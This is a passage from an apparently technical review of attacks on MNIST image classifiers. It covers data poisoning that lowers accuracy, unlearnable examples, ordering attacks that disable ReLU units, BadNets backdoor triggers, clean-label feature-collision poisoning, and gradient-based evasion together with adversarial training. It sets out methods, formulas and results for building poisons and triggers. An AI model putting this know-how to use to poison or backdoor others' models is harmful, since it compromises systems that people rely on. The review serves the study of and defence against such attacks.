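| Fully connected network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| CNN | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

An attacker who did not know the model's architecture would have done best to design the poison for a CNN. Poison designed for a CNN harmed logistic regression even more than poison designed for logistic regression. Muñoz-González and colleagues had found no such advantage in 2017. Their CNN poison affected logistic regression about as much as random label flips did, and their logistic regression poison had no effect on the CNN. But their CNN poison had barely worked on the CNN itself, so there was little harm to transfer.

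In these transfer tests, the attacker still had the victim's exact clean data. An attacker who adds images to a public collection may know most of that data, but one who contributes to a private dataset would have to estimate the clean gradient from similar images, which would make the cancellation less exact.

The main results for Gradient Canceling come from the unclipped attack, which can use pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1. Ordinary image files could not hold such values, so an attacker would need access to the data after the victim had loaded and scaled the images. A simple range check would also reveal the poisoned images.

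Clipping reduced the CNN's accuracy loss by almost two fifths, to 5.87 points at 3% and 12.50 points at 10%. These figures are more relevant to an attacker who can only submit images. The damage is still serious at 3%, where the network makes 674 errors on the test set instead of 87 and the drop in accuracy is about five times as large as TGDA's.

Replacing clean images with poisoned ones lowered accuracy only slightly more than adding poisoned images did. When Lu and colleagues removed about 3% of the clean images at random to make room for the unclipped poison, the drop in accuracy rose from 9.55 to 9.62 percentage points. An attacker who removed the most useful clean images might lower accuracy further.

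### Altering every training image

The attacks so far leave the victim with a large set of clean images. An attacker who can alter the whole training set faces a much easier problem, because no clean gradient opposes the poison. The inner problem becomes

ŵ = arg min over w of F(P),

where P contains a slightly altered version of every training image and F no longer includes any clean ones. Feng and colleagues used this approach on MNIST in *Learning to Confuse*. Other researchers call such altered images unlearnable examples and propose them as a defence. People who publish photographs, for instance, could alter them first so that nobody can train a useful classifier on them.

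An attacker can make images unlearnable by adding marks that make their labels too easy to predict. MNIST digits fit in a box of 20 by 20 pixels, so most of the 384 pixels outside the central box are black in nearly every image. Suppose the attacker assigns 38 of these pixels to each digit and raises them by 0.1 in every training image of that digit. The values of those 38 pixels then add up to about 3.8 for the right digit and about 0 for the others. A network can learn to read the label from these faint marks, after which its loss is low and further training does little to teach it the shapes of the digits. Unaltered test images lack the marks, so the network cannot use them to classify those images.

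The error-minimising noise method works on this principle. It chooses changes to the training images that make the training loss as low as possible, so that the network associates the noise with the label. In 2022, Lu and colleagues compared it with a simplified form of TGDA that had no explicit limit on the size of its changes. They used CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, and ResNet-18, a deep convolutional network. The table gives the network's accuracy on clean test images.

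| Share of the training set altered | Error-minimising noise: accuracy (%) | Simplified TGDA: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95 | 94.95 |
| 20% | 94.38 | 93.22 |
| 40% | 93.10 | 92.80 |
| 60% | 91.90 | 91.85 |
| 80% | 86.85 | 85.77 |
| 100% | 19.93 | 16.65 |

With every image altered, the network did little better than the 10% it would get by guessing. With 80% altered and the rest left clean, it reached about 86%. The digit example suggests that this is because the network has to learn what the objects look like to classify the clean images, and can then classify the test images too. Some of the accuracy lost with 80% altered probably comes from having fewer clean images to learn from.

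Error-minimising noise barely lowered accuracy when the poisoned images were a small addition to a clean dataset. At a poison fraction of 3%, it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 by 0.19 points, about as much as wrong labels did. The near-total failure caused by poisoning the whole training set is therefore very weak evidence of what an attacker could do by controlling a few per cent of it.

### Training order and inactive units

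In *Let the Neurons Die* (September 2026), Li, Qiu and colleagues tried to exploit a weakness of ReLU in a fully connected network trained on MNIST for five epochs. If a unit's input is negative for every training image, its output is always zero and it receives no gradient, so it may stay inactive for the rest of training. They tried to cause this first by changing only the order of the training images, and then by adding synthetic ones.

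In the ordering attack, the program draws 5,000 candidates from the training set and tests each one as the next training image. It picks the candidate that leaves the smallest sum of weights in a chosen layer, since low weights make negative inputs more likely. It repeats this to select up to 100 images. The victim model trains on these before the other 59,900 or more, with every image and label unchanged.

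| Images placed first | Accuracy after one epoch (%) | Accuracy after five epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean training) | 92.96 | 95.93 |
| 20 | 93.02 | 95.39 |
| 50 | 92.73 | 95.67 |
| 75 | 91.95 | 95.27 |
| 100 | 92.06 | 95.04 |

The largest final drop, 0.89 points, is 89 extra errors. That is too many to explain by chance in the choice of test images, even if the two networks made no errors in common. But Li and colleagues trained only one network for each condition, so they could not tell how much of the drop came from ordinary variation between training runs. The drop was smaller with 50 images than with 20, which suggests that this variation matters.

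The poisoning attack had a much larger effect. Li and colleagues first put a separate network into a bad state, either with the ordering attack or by rearranging its weights so that negative contributions accumulated. They calculated the gradient that examples of one digit would produce in that state. They then optimised synthetic images to produce a gradient in the same direction, labelled 200 of them as that digit and added these to the 60,000 clean images. The victim network started from its own random weights and was trained on the images in shuffled order.

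After five epochs, most of the poisoned networks were about 86% to 88% accurate, compared with about 96% for the clean one. The poison fraction was only 0.33%, about a ninth of what Gradient Canceling used to lower accuracy by 9.55 points. If the result holds up, this is by far the most damaging attack on MNIST for the amount of poison used.

The attack's effect was inconsistent and depended on the label. Images labelled 9 caused no lasting drop in accuracy with either version of the attack. When Li and colleagues added 200 images for each of the ten digits, the network recovered to nearly its clean accuracy within five epochs, although it had received ten times as much poison. Some recoveries were sudden, and in one case the accuracy jumped from about 87% to between 94% and 95% in the last epoch.

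The network may have temporarily stopped recognising one digit. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test images, so this would lower accuracy by about ten points, and accuracy would jump when the network began to recognise the digit again. Accuracy for each digit and a count of inactive units would test this explanation, but Li and colleagues report only overall accuracy. The clean network was also far from fully trained, with an accuracy of 95.93%. Lu and colleagues' fully connected network reached 98.04% after 100 epochs. Longer training might have allowed more of the poisoned networks to recover.

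Li and colleagues leave convolutional networks to future work. A convolutional filter should be harder to disable than a fully connected unit. In the first layer of the BadNets network, for example, each filter produces 576 outputs per image, and the filter stops receiving gradients only if all 576 are negative for every training image.

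## Experiments aimed at chosen inputs: single targets and triggers

Poisoning that lowers overall accuracy is easy to notice, because anyone with a clean test set can measure the drop. An attacker who cares only about certain inputs does better to leave the network's other outputs unchanged, so that its owner has no reason to replace it. Researchers have studied two such attacks in detail. A backdoor makes the network misclassify any image that carries a trigger, while targeted poisoning makes it misclassify a specific image that the attacker chose in advance.

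### Why a clean test set is not enough

Gu and colleagues consider a victim who pays an outside company to train a network. The victim accepts the network only if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches some threshold. The attacker, who works for the company, never sees this set but can assume that it contains ordinary images. The attacker therefore needs the network to be accurate on ordinary images, but can choose any answers for images with the trigger. Testing more ordinary digits does not show the victim how the network responds to the trigger, because none of those digits contains it.

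Experimenters therefore report both clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unaltered test images, and the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs to which the model assigns the label the attacker wanted.

A backdoor's success rate depends on which images the experimenter counts. Khan and Abusaqer put the trigger only on test images outside the attacker's target class. *Poisoning Attacks*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch software library, puts it on all 1,000 test images, including images of the digit 1, which is the target class. About 13% of the test images are 1s, so a classifier that labeled every image correctly despite the trigger would still have a success rate of about 13%.

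For targeted poisoning, a single network gives only one success or failure. To measure a success rate, the experimenter has to repeat the attack with different targets, training a new network each time. Clean accuracy is even less informative here, since misclassifying one of the 10,000 test images lowers it by only 0.01 percentage points.

### BadNets on MNIST

Gu and colleagues started from the CNN described earlier, which gets 99.5% of clean digits right. They tried two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They first checked that this corner is dark in the original images, to make sure no ordinary digit would set off the backdoor.

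The victim has fixed the architecture, so the attacker has to create the backdoor in a single ordinary CNN by changing its weights. An attacker who could redesign the network could get the same behaviour by combining three networks: one that classifies digits correctly, one that outputs the attacker's answers, and one that detects the trigger and chooses between them.

To do this, Gu and colleagues picked training images at random, added copies with the trigger and gave the copies the attacker's labels. The original images stayed in the training set with their correct labels. They used two labelling rules:

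- In the single-target attack, a triggered digit i gets the label j. They tried all 90 pairs of different digits.
- In the all-to-all attack, every triggered digit gets the label of the next digit up, with 9 presumably becoming 0.

The error on triggered digits is measured against the attacker's labels, so a low error means a successful attack. In the 90 single-target attacks with the one-pixel trigger, this error never exceeded 0.09%, a success rate of at least 99.91%. The error on clean digits ranged from 0.05 percentage points below the original network's to 0.17 points above it. The largest increase amounts to 17 extra errors on 10,000 images and, as the worst result from 90 networks, may partly reflect ordinary variation between training runs.

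The all-to-all attack is more demanding because the network has to recognise the digit as well as detect the trigger. In a single-target attack, it could answer j whenever it detects the trigger. The table gives the error for each digit in per cent.

| Network and test images | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, clean digits | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 1.19 | 0.50 |
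| Backdoored network, clean digits | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Backdoored network, triggered digits | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.56 |

The backdoored network produced the attacker's label for triggered digits almost as reliably as it produced the correct label for clean ones. Nines were the hardest digit in all three rows. One would expect this if the network still processes each digit in the usual way and the trigger only changes the label it outputs.

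Gu and colleagues then looked at pictures of the first-layer filter weights in the all-to-all networks. With either trigger, some filters appeared to respond specifically to the trigger. This is suggestive, but removing those filters and retesting the network would have been stronger evidence.

The attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set. A larger share lowered the error on triggered digits and raised the error on clean digits. In some of the attacks, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size or batch size before training would converge, which a company that trains the network can do but someone who only contributes images cannot.

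Other experiments suggest that an attacker can manage with less. Khan and Abusaqer's backdoors succeeded at 5% with fixed training settings, though not on a CNN. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, added only 864 images to the 60,000 MNIST digits, a poison fraction of 1.4%. Their trigger was a whole style of image, the digit 4 printed in computer fonts. They trained ten fully connected networks, each with a different label for the printed fours, and tested them on 152 other printed fours. On average, the networks gave the attacker's label 99.2% of the time. Clean accuracy averaged 97.77%, compared with 97.97% for a network without the backdoor. (In one of the ten networks the attacker's label was 4, so the "attack" there taught the correct answer.)

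### Why a trigger is easy to learn

At a poison fraction of 3%, the best attack on overall accuracy reduced the MNIST CNN's accuracy by about ten points and required a careful search for images. A trigger such as a white square in the corner requires no search. The difference arises because the clean examples counteract general damage but do little against a trigger.

A linear classifier can separate sevens from ones with the score w·x + b, where a positive score means 7. The derivative of the loss with respect to one pixel's weight is the derivative with respect to the score, multiplied by that pixel's value. If a corner pixel is 0 in every clean image, the clean images contribute nothing to the gradient for its weight. Only the poisoned images move that weight, and they keep moving it until the classifier gives them the attacker's label. The change has no effect on clean digits, because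 the classifier multiplies the new weight by 0.

A CNN applies the same filter weights across the whole image, so clean digits affect them. But a filter that detects isolated bright dots produces a map of where the dots are, and later layers have separate weights for the corner of that map. If the filter outputs zero on the blank corner of a clean digit, that digit contributes no gradient to those later weights.

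The size of the trigger matters because many training methods include regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Suppose a seven has a score of 6 and the attacker wants to make it negative. With a one-pixel trigger, that pixel needs a weight of about −6, which adds 36 to a penalty on squared weights. With nine white pixels, each needs a weight of about −0.67, and the squares add up to 4. In general, spreading the same change over k pixels divides the penalty by k.

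In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of effect on MNIST by training linear and other convex classifiers on 1,500 images of sevens and ones, with a random 3 by 3 patch as the trigger. They gradually raised the weight of the poisoned images in the training loss from 0 to 1 and tracked the loss on triggered test images. Across their experiments, classifiers learned the backdoor faster when there were more poisoned images, when the trigger was larger or more visible, and when regularisation was weaker. With strong enough regularisation, some classifiers stayed accurate on clean images without learning the backdoor. Their tests on deep networks used photographs, so they do not show whether regularisation can achieve this for a CNN on MNIST.

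Adding clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small fully connected network on 500 digits from 0 to 4, each with a white corner patch and the label 7. The training data also included correctly labelled fives, sixes, eights and nines. The network classified 9.8% of test images of these four digits as sevens when they carried the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised the rate to 60.5%, although the poison then made up a much smaller share of the data. The network almost never classified these test images as sevens when they had no patch.

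In the first training set, the digits from 0 to 4 always came with the patch, so either the digit's shape or the patch could explain the label 7. Let s be the network's evidence for a 7 from the shape, and r its evidence from the patch. The network can fit the poisoned images as long as s + r is large, but fitting clean images of the same digits also requires s to be small, so r must be large. Clarke and colleagues propose a regression model that follows this reasoning. Gu and colleagues' attack always provides both clean and triggered versions, since the original of every triggered digit remains in the training set.

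### Feature learning and weak triggers

An attacker who fears inspection would prefer a faint trigger and few poisoned images. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculated how one can compensate for the other. They analysed a model with two classes and the score

f(x) = w·x + k(u·x)² + c.

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second is the square of how far the input lies along a direction u, with k setting the strength of the response. The attacker takes a fraction π of the points in one class, shifts each in the direction of the trigger and gives it the other class's label.

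Seddik and Seddik compare two training regimes. In the linear regime, k is zero and training can only adjust the weights on the original inputs. This represents "lazy" training, in which a network's internal features stay practically fixed and only how it combines them changes. In the feature-learning regime, the model also has a feature adapted to the poisoned data. For the calculation, they set this feature's direction, u, to the one that best detects the trigger. When gradient descent chose u in a simple synthetic case, u reached 64% to 95% of the maximum alignment with the trigger.

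Let A be the size of the trigger relative to the natural spread of the data in its direction. If π is small, the linear model learns a weight on the trigger proportional to πA. A triggered input lies a distance A along that direction, so its score changes by an amount proportional to πA². In the feature-learning model, k is proportional to πA², and the model multiplies k by the square of the distance, so for a large trigger the score changes by an amount proportional to πA⁴.

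This matters a lot to an attacker with little poison. If π is cut to a hundredth, keeping πA² constant requires a trigger ten times as strong, while keeping πA⁴ constant requires one only about 3.2 times as strong. In both regimes, the poison's main effect on clean inputs helps one class as much as it harms the other, so overall accuracy changes only in proportion to π².

Seddik and Seddik used threes and eights for the MNIST test. The trigger was the direction in which images of the same digit vary most, so it was spread over the image rather than confined to a corner patch. They report training on 10,000 points drawn from normal distributions fitted to the digits, not on the digits themselves. The next table gives the attack success rate at trigger strengths of 1, 3 and 5.

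| Poisoned share of the source class | Feature-learning model: success (%) | Linear model: success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97 / 99 / 100 | 15 / 28 / 59 |
| 2% | 99 / 100 / 100 | 16 / 44 / 86 |
| 5% | 99 / 100 / 100 | 22 / 82 / 99 |

Only one of the two classes contains poison. With 5% of that class poisoned (2.5% of the whole training set) and the weakest trigger, the attack succeeded on 99% of triggered inputs with the feature-learning model and on 22% with the linear one. Clean accuracy stayed at 97% for the feature-learning model and 85% for the linear one, whatever the amount of poison.

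The linear model makes errors on about 15% of inputs anyway, so the backdoor probably accounts for only about 7 of the 22 points. The theory also predicts the same clean accuracy in both regimes, but the two models reached 97% and 85%. They must therefore differ in some way that the theory does not describe, and this could explain part of the gap in attack success. Seddik and Seddik provide better support with a further experiment, in which they trained a neural network in each regime. On MNIST and three other datasets, and at every poison fraction, a weaker trigger was enough to attack the network that learned its features.

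The result does not mean that linear models are safe. At 5% poison, the strongest trigger in the table succeeded 99% of the time on the linear model, and Khan and Abusaqer's white squares did about as well on theirs. The theory can explain this, since corner pixels hardly vary among clean digits and a white patch there is enormous relative to their natural spread. (Seddik and Seddik describe the effect of spread the other way round in their text, but this is what their formula implies.)

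### Triggers with correct labels

Anyone who checked the labels could find the poison in all these attacks, because a 7 with a white square is plainly mislabeled as a 0. A clean-label attack avoids this by poisoning images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class.

Correct labels make a backdoor harder to plant. Once the network confidently gives an image the right label, that image has little effect on training, so the network is unlikely to learn to use a trigger added to it. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes an attack that compensates by putting the trigger on 20% or 30% of the images in the chosen class. For an MNIST digit with 6,000 training images, that would be 1,200 or 1,800 images, which is 2% or 3% of the training set.

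*A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption Without Label Poisoning* (2019) applies this approach to MNIST. The trigger is a faint ramp of brightness across the image. The attacker can keep the ramp weak in the training images, which someone might inspect, and strengthen it at test time to make the attack more effective.

### Feature collision

Targeted poisoning uses no trigger. An attacker who controls the labels can simply add the target image to the training set with the wrong label and let the network memorise it. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) developed a method for an attacker who can only submit images that other people will label.

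Let t be the target image, say a photograph of a fish that the attacker wants the network to call a dog. Let b be a base image, an ordinary picture of a dog. Write f(x) for the features of an image x, meaning the numbers that reach the network's last layer. The attacker looks for the poison

p = arg min over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term moves the poison towards the fish in the network's features. The second keeps its pixels close to the dog, so that a person will label it "dog", and β sets the balance between them. The search starts at b and alternates between two steps. The first is a gradient step that reduces the distance between the features. If x′ is the result and η the step size, the second step pulls the image back towards the base:

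x = (x′ + ηβb)/(1 + ηβ).

The method suits a victim who reuses a feature extractor, a network that someone else has already trained, and trains only a new last layer. The features then stay where the attacker put them. For two classes, the last layer computes a score w·f(x) + c, and the scores of the poison and the target can differ by at most

‖w‖ · ‖f(p) − f(t)‖.

If the trained network classifies the poison as "dog" by a margin larger than this, it also classifies the fish as a dog. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) states the condition in similar terms. The attacker has to know the feature extractor, because two images with nearly the same features in one network may have very different features in another.

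Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on InceptionV3, a large pretrained network, with 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. They ran it 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single poisoned image, and it succeeded every time. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Clean accuracy, originally 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and by 0.4 at most. The attack succeeded just as often when they limited the change in each pixel to 2 on the 0–255 scale.

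They point out that such a perfect record is unusual. The last layer had 2,048 trainable weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. They did not test MNIST, where the ratio of parameters to images is much less favourable to the attack. The last layer of the BadNets network has 5,130 trainable parameters and the full training set has 60,000 images, so retraining this layer is not guaranteed to fit a single poison image that is hard to fit.

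The attack is also much weaker if the victim retrains the whole network. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, using frogs as bases and airplanes as targets. A single poisoned frog did not make the network misclassify the target airplane. In the experiment with dogs and fish, where the feature extractor was fixed, the decision boundary had rotated by 23 degrees on average to put the poison on the side matching its label. When all layers were trained, the boundary hardly moved. Instead, the earlier layers changed, and the poisoned frog's features moved back among those of the other frogs while the airplane's stayed where they were.

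To stop the network from separating the two, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image:

b ← γt + (1 − γ)b, with an opacity γ of up to 0.3.

The attack also used about 50 poisons made from different base images. With dogs as bases and a bird as the target, it succeeded about 60% of the time. That rate came from 30 trials, so the margin of error is about 18 points either way. With frogs as bases and airplanes as targets, the rate was 53% for random targets and 70% for the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. The attack failed without the blending, without the feature optimisation, or with a single base image for all the poisons.

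Even these tests favoured the attacker, because the victim started from pretrained weights and trained for only 10 more epochs at a very low learning rate. The blending would also be harder to hide on MNIST. A bird blended in at 30% opacity can disappear into the background of a photograph, but a white 7 at the same opacity would show up as grey strokes on the black background of another digit.

### What the attacker must do at test time

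Both attacks are causative, but a backdoor also needs someone to submit an image with the trigger, which resembles evasion. An experimenter can tell a backdoor from evasion by adding the same trigger to inputs for a cleanly trained network. If that network also outputs the attacker's chosen label, the trigger works as an evasion attack and the poison was unnecessary.

In a targeted poisoning attack, the attacker does not alter the test input. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's message, so it cannot use evasion or a backdoor that needs an added trigger. But it can send emails that end up in the filter's training data. Similarly, someone who passes a staffed security desk may be unable to wear an accessory that would fool a face recognition system.

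In exchange, the attacker has to know the target in advance. The poison in these experiments worked on one image, and each new target needed new poison and another round of training. With a backdoor, the attacker can put the trigger on any number of images, including ones made after training. Liu and colleagues' experiment with printed fours falls between the two, because the attacker has to submit an unusual kind of image but does not have to alter it.

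## Evasion on the same digits, and direct comparisons with poisoning

An ordinary CNN that classifies more than 99% of clean MNIST digits correctly gets almost none right under an evasion attack that can change every pixel by up to 0.3. The best poisoning attack on an MNIST CNN at a poison fraction of 3% lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. These figures suggest that evasion is far more harmful, but the errors were counted on different images and the attackers were limited in different ways.

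### The search for a small change

Let x be a test image with label y, and let δ be the change to it. The attacker tries to

maximise ℓ(w; x + δ, y) over δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε and every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

Training minimises this same loss by varying the weights w with the images fixed, while evasion keeps w fixed and varies the image. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t minimises ℓ(w; x + δ, t) instead.

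Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a one-step approximation called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(w; x, y)).

Every pixel moves by the full ε, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss.

Take a picture of four pixels, x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1), and a linear classifier with the score

2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 3x₄ − 0.5,

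where a positive score means 7 and a negative score means 1. The score is 1.1, which gives "7" a probability of 75%. If the picture really is a 7, the attacker wants a lower score, so the pixels with positive weights go down and those with negative weights go up. With ε = 0.2, the picture becomes (0.7, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3). Its score is −0.2, and the classifier now answers 1. The score fell by 1.3, which is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes (6.5).

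That sum grows with the number of pixels, so tiny changes can add up. With 784 pixels and weights all of size 0.05, changing each pixel by 0.1 can move the score by 0.1 × 784 × 0.05, or about 3.9. If the changes were in random directions, most would cancel, and the typical shift would be only 0.1 × √784 × 0.05 = 0.14. A real attack on MNIST moves the score by somewhat less than 3.9 because black pixels cannot get darker.

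Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller step size α and recalculates the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓℓ(w; xₜ, y))).

Here Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the range 0 to 1. On a linear score, PGD ends up at the same image as FGSM because the signs of the gradient never change. In a ReLU network, units switch on and off as the image changes, so the best direction also changes and the extra steps help.

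### One gradient through a fixed network

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, put evasion and poisoning into one framework. If L is the loss the attacker wants to raise and x the image under the attacker's control, the gradient is

∇ₓL + (∂w/∂x)ᵀ ∇_w L.

In evasion, the weights do not depend on the test image, so ∂w/∂x is zero and only the first term remains. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network. In poisoning, the poisoned image is not among the validation images, so the first term is normally zero and only the second remains. Computing the second term requires either an inverse Hessian or a backward pass through all of training.

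Evasion takes much less computation than poisoning. A 50-step PGD attack on all 10,000 test images needs 500,000 image gradients, about an eighth of the 4.2 million needed to train Lu and colleagues' CNN once, for 100 epochs on 42,000 images. Their TGDA attack took 75 hours to make its poison.

Biggio and Roli note that an attacker can optimise each evasion image independently. But poisoned images all affect the same weights, so the best choice for one depends on the others.

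### The MNIST record from 2013 to 2017

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradient descent to evade SVMs and neural networks, first on handwritten digits and then on malicious PDF files. Their attacker cannot change the training data and must keep the altered input within a set distance of the original. They argued that the attacker should aim for a confident error, because the defender could adjust the threshold slightly and catch an input that barely crosses the boundary.

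They also noticed that gradient descent can reach regions with no training data, where the classifier's score means little. To prevent this, they added a term that pulls the input towards known examples of the class it is meant to imitate.

The same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported finding such images for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, including ones trained on MNIST. The changes were hard to see. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained from scratch on a separate set of digits, so an attacker did not need the victim's exact weights. The paper had no results for convolutional networks on MNIST.

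Their search balanced the size of the change against the loss for the wrong label. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) repeated it on a fully connected MNIST network and found an average distortion of 0.089 across 900 images, about eight times the 0.0107 for a network that classifies photographs.

Training on random noise does little to prevent evasion. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one MNIST network on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another on digits with random changes of up to ε per pixel. The networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM images, with a confidence of over 97%. The calculation above suggests that this is because random changes rarely add up the way an attacker's do.

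Some early defences appeared to work only because the attacks were weak. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the output probabilities of another network, withstood existing attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed stronger attacks for three measures of change to an image: the number of altered pixels, the straight-line distance from the original image, and the largest change to any pixel. They found that distillation provided little protection against these attacks.

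Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, had more success with adversarial training. It looks for the weights that minimise the average of

max over δ of ℓ(w; x + δ, y).

For each batch, the program runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights using the altered images and their correct labels. It has to repeat the attack throughout training because the network's weak points change as it learns.

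The method depends on PGD finding nearly the worst change. To check this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. They concluded that attacks using only gradients were unlikely to find much worse changes, although they could not rule out isolated ones. They also found that a network needs more capacity to resist attacks than to classify clean images.

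Their best MNIST network was more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried at ε = 0.3, and more than 95% accurate against attacks designed for other networks. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the figures were only 46% and 64%.

MNIST is easier to defend because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. At ε = 0.3, a black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7. A network that first rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 would remove these changes, leaving only the grey pixels at the edges of strokes vulnerable. No such defence works at ε = 0.5, because an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey rectangle.

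### Robust accuracy in 2026

Recent work on MNIST mostly tries to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) used the CNN architecture of Mądry and colleagues and attacked only some of the images in each training batch. They chose the images for which harmless edits, such as shifting or erasing part of the picture, changed the network's scores most relative to the size of the edit. They tested the network against PGD with 50 steps of 0.01 and a bound of 0.3. Thirty steps are enough to reach the bound, and the other 20 can correct pixels that first moved the wrong way.

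| Training method | Share of each batch attacked | Accuracy on clean digits (%) | Accuracy on attacked digits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 99.36 | 0.29 |
| Adversarial | 100% | 98.71 | 93.86 |
| Adversarial, images chosen at random | 20% | 97.29 | 91.82 |
| Adversarial, images chosen by sensitivity to edits | 20% | 98.77 | 93.52 |
| Adversarial, images chosen by sensitivity to edits | 30% | 98.89 | 93.74 |

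Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by more than 93 points and caused only 65 extra errors on the 10,000 clean digits. Attacking a fifth of the images during training worked almost as well as attacking all of them. Photographs are much harder to defend. On CIFAR-10, with a bound of only 8/255 (about 0.03), full adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 83.46% to 73.87%, and accuracy under attack reached 36.09%.

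The 93.86% may not be an improvement on the 89% from 2017, which was the accuracy against the strongest of several attacks. Other new results are even harder to compare with earlier ones. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes a network that compares images with learned typical examples and limits how quickly its outputs can change with the input. It kept about 81% accuracy at ε = 0.2 and 43% at ε = 0.4 against the one-step FGSM attack, but PGD would probably lower these figures.

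Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on a network's true robustness, because a better attack might find more errors. Proving that no change within the bound can alter the network's answer gives a lower limit. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both kinds of figure on three datasets, including MNIST. MNIST is also one of the settings in *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can devise better adversarial training methods.

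### Different budgets and different test images

The table below lists what limits the attacker in each kind of experiment, and on which images experimenters count the errors.

| Attack | Usual budget | Images that count |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Pixel change per test image (ε) | Altered test images |
| Adding poisoned images to lower accuracy | Poison fraction (ρ), sometimes with a limit on pixel values | Unaltered test images |
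| Altering the whole training set | Pixel change per training image (ε) | Unaltered test images |
| Targeted poisoning | Number of poisoned images, often with a limit on how unusual they look | One unaltered test image per trained network |
| Backdoor | Poison fraction and the size or strength of the trigger | Test images with the trigger |

A value of ε, which limits how far each image can move, cannot be converted into an equivalent value of ρ, which limits how many images the attacker can add.

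Evasion and poisoning can be roughly compared by counting errors over all the inputs a network receives. In Asante and colleagues' experiment, ordinary training gave 99.36% accuracy on clean digits and 0.29% on attacked ones. An evader who alters a share s of all inputs therefore lowers overall accuracy by about 99 × s points. To match the 9.55-point drop that Gradient Canceling caused at ρ = 3%, the evader would have to alter 9.6% of all inputs. Matching the 5.87-point drop caused by the version with valid pixel values would require altering 5.9%.

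The poisoner makes 1,260 images once, and they keep causing errors. An evader who altered the same number of test images would cause about 1,250 errors. The valid-pixel poison would cause that many after the network had classified about 21,000 digits. Unlike the evader, though, the poisoner in this attack does not choose which digits the network misclassifies. The calculation also combines figures from two different CNNs.

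The ranking can even reverse depending on how the victim trains. The adversarially trained CNN lost only 4.85 points under evasion, less than an ordinary CNN lost to the valid-pixel poison. The attackers also had different information, since only the evader knew the network's final weights.

### What transfers between classifiers

Demontis and colleagues avoided some of these problems by studying when an attack designed for one classifier works on another, a question that applies equally to poisoning and evasion. An attacker who cannot see the victim's classifier can train a substitute, called a surrogate, on similar data and design the attack against it.

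Suppose that the attacker can move an input by a straight-line distance of at most ε, where the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For a small move, the victim's loss rises by approximately

ε · ‖∇ₓℓ‖ · cos θ,

where ∇ₓℓ is the victim's gradient and θ is the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient. An attack on the victim itself has cos θ = 1. In the four-pixel example, a surrogate with weights (1, −2, 1, −2) has a cosine of 0.88 with the true weights (2, −1, 0.5, −3), so the transferred attack moves the score 88% as far. The same formula applies to poisoning if ℓ is the validation loss and x the poisoned image.

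Demontis and colleagues tested both attacks on MNIST eights and nines, with ten random splits of the data. For each type of classifier, they trained one version with strong regularisation and one with weak regularisation.

| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
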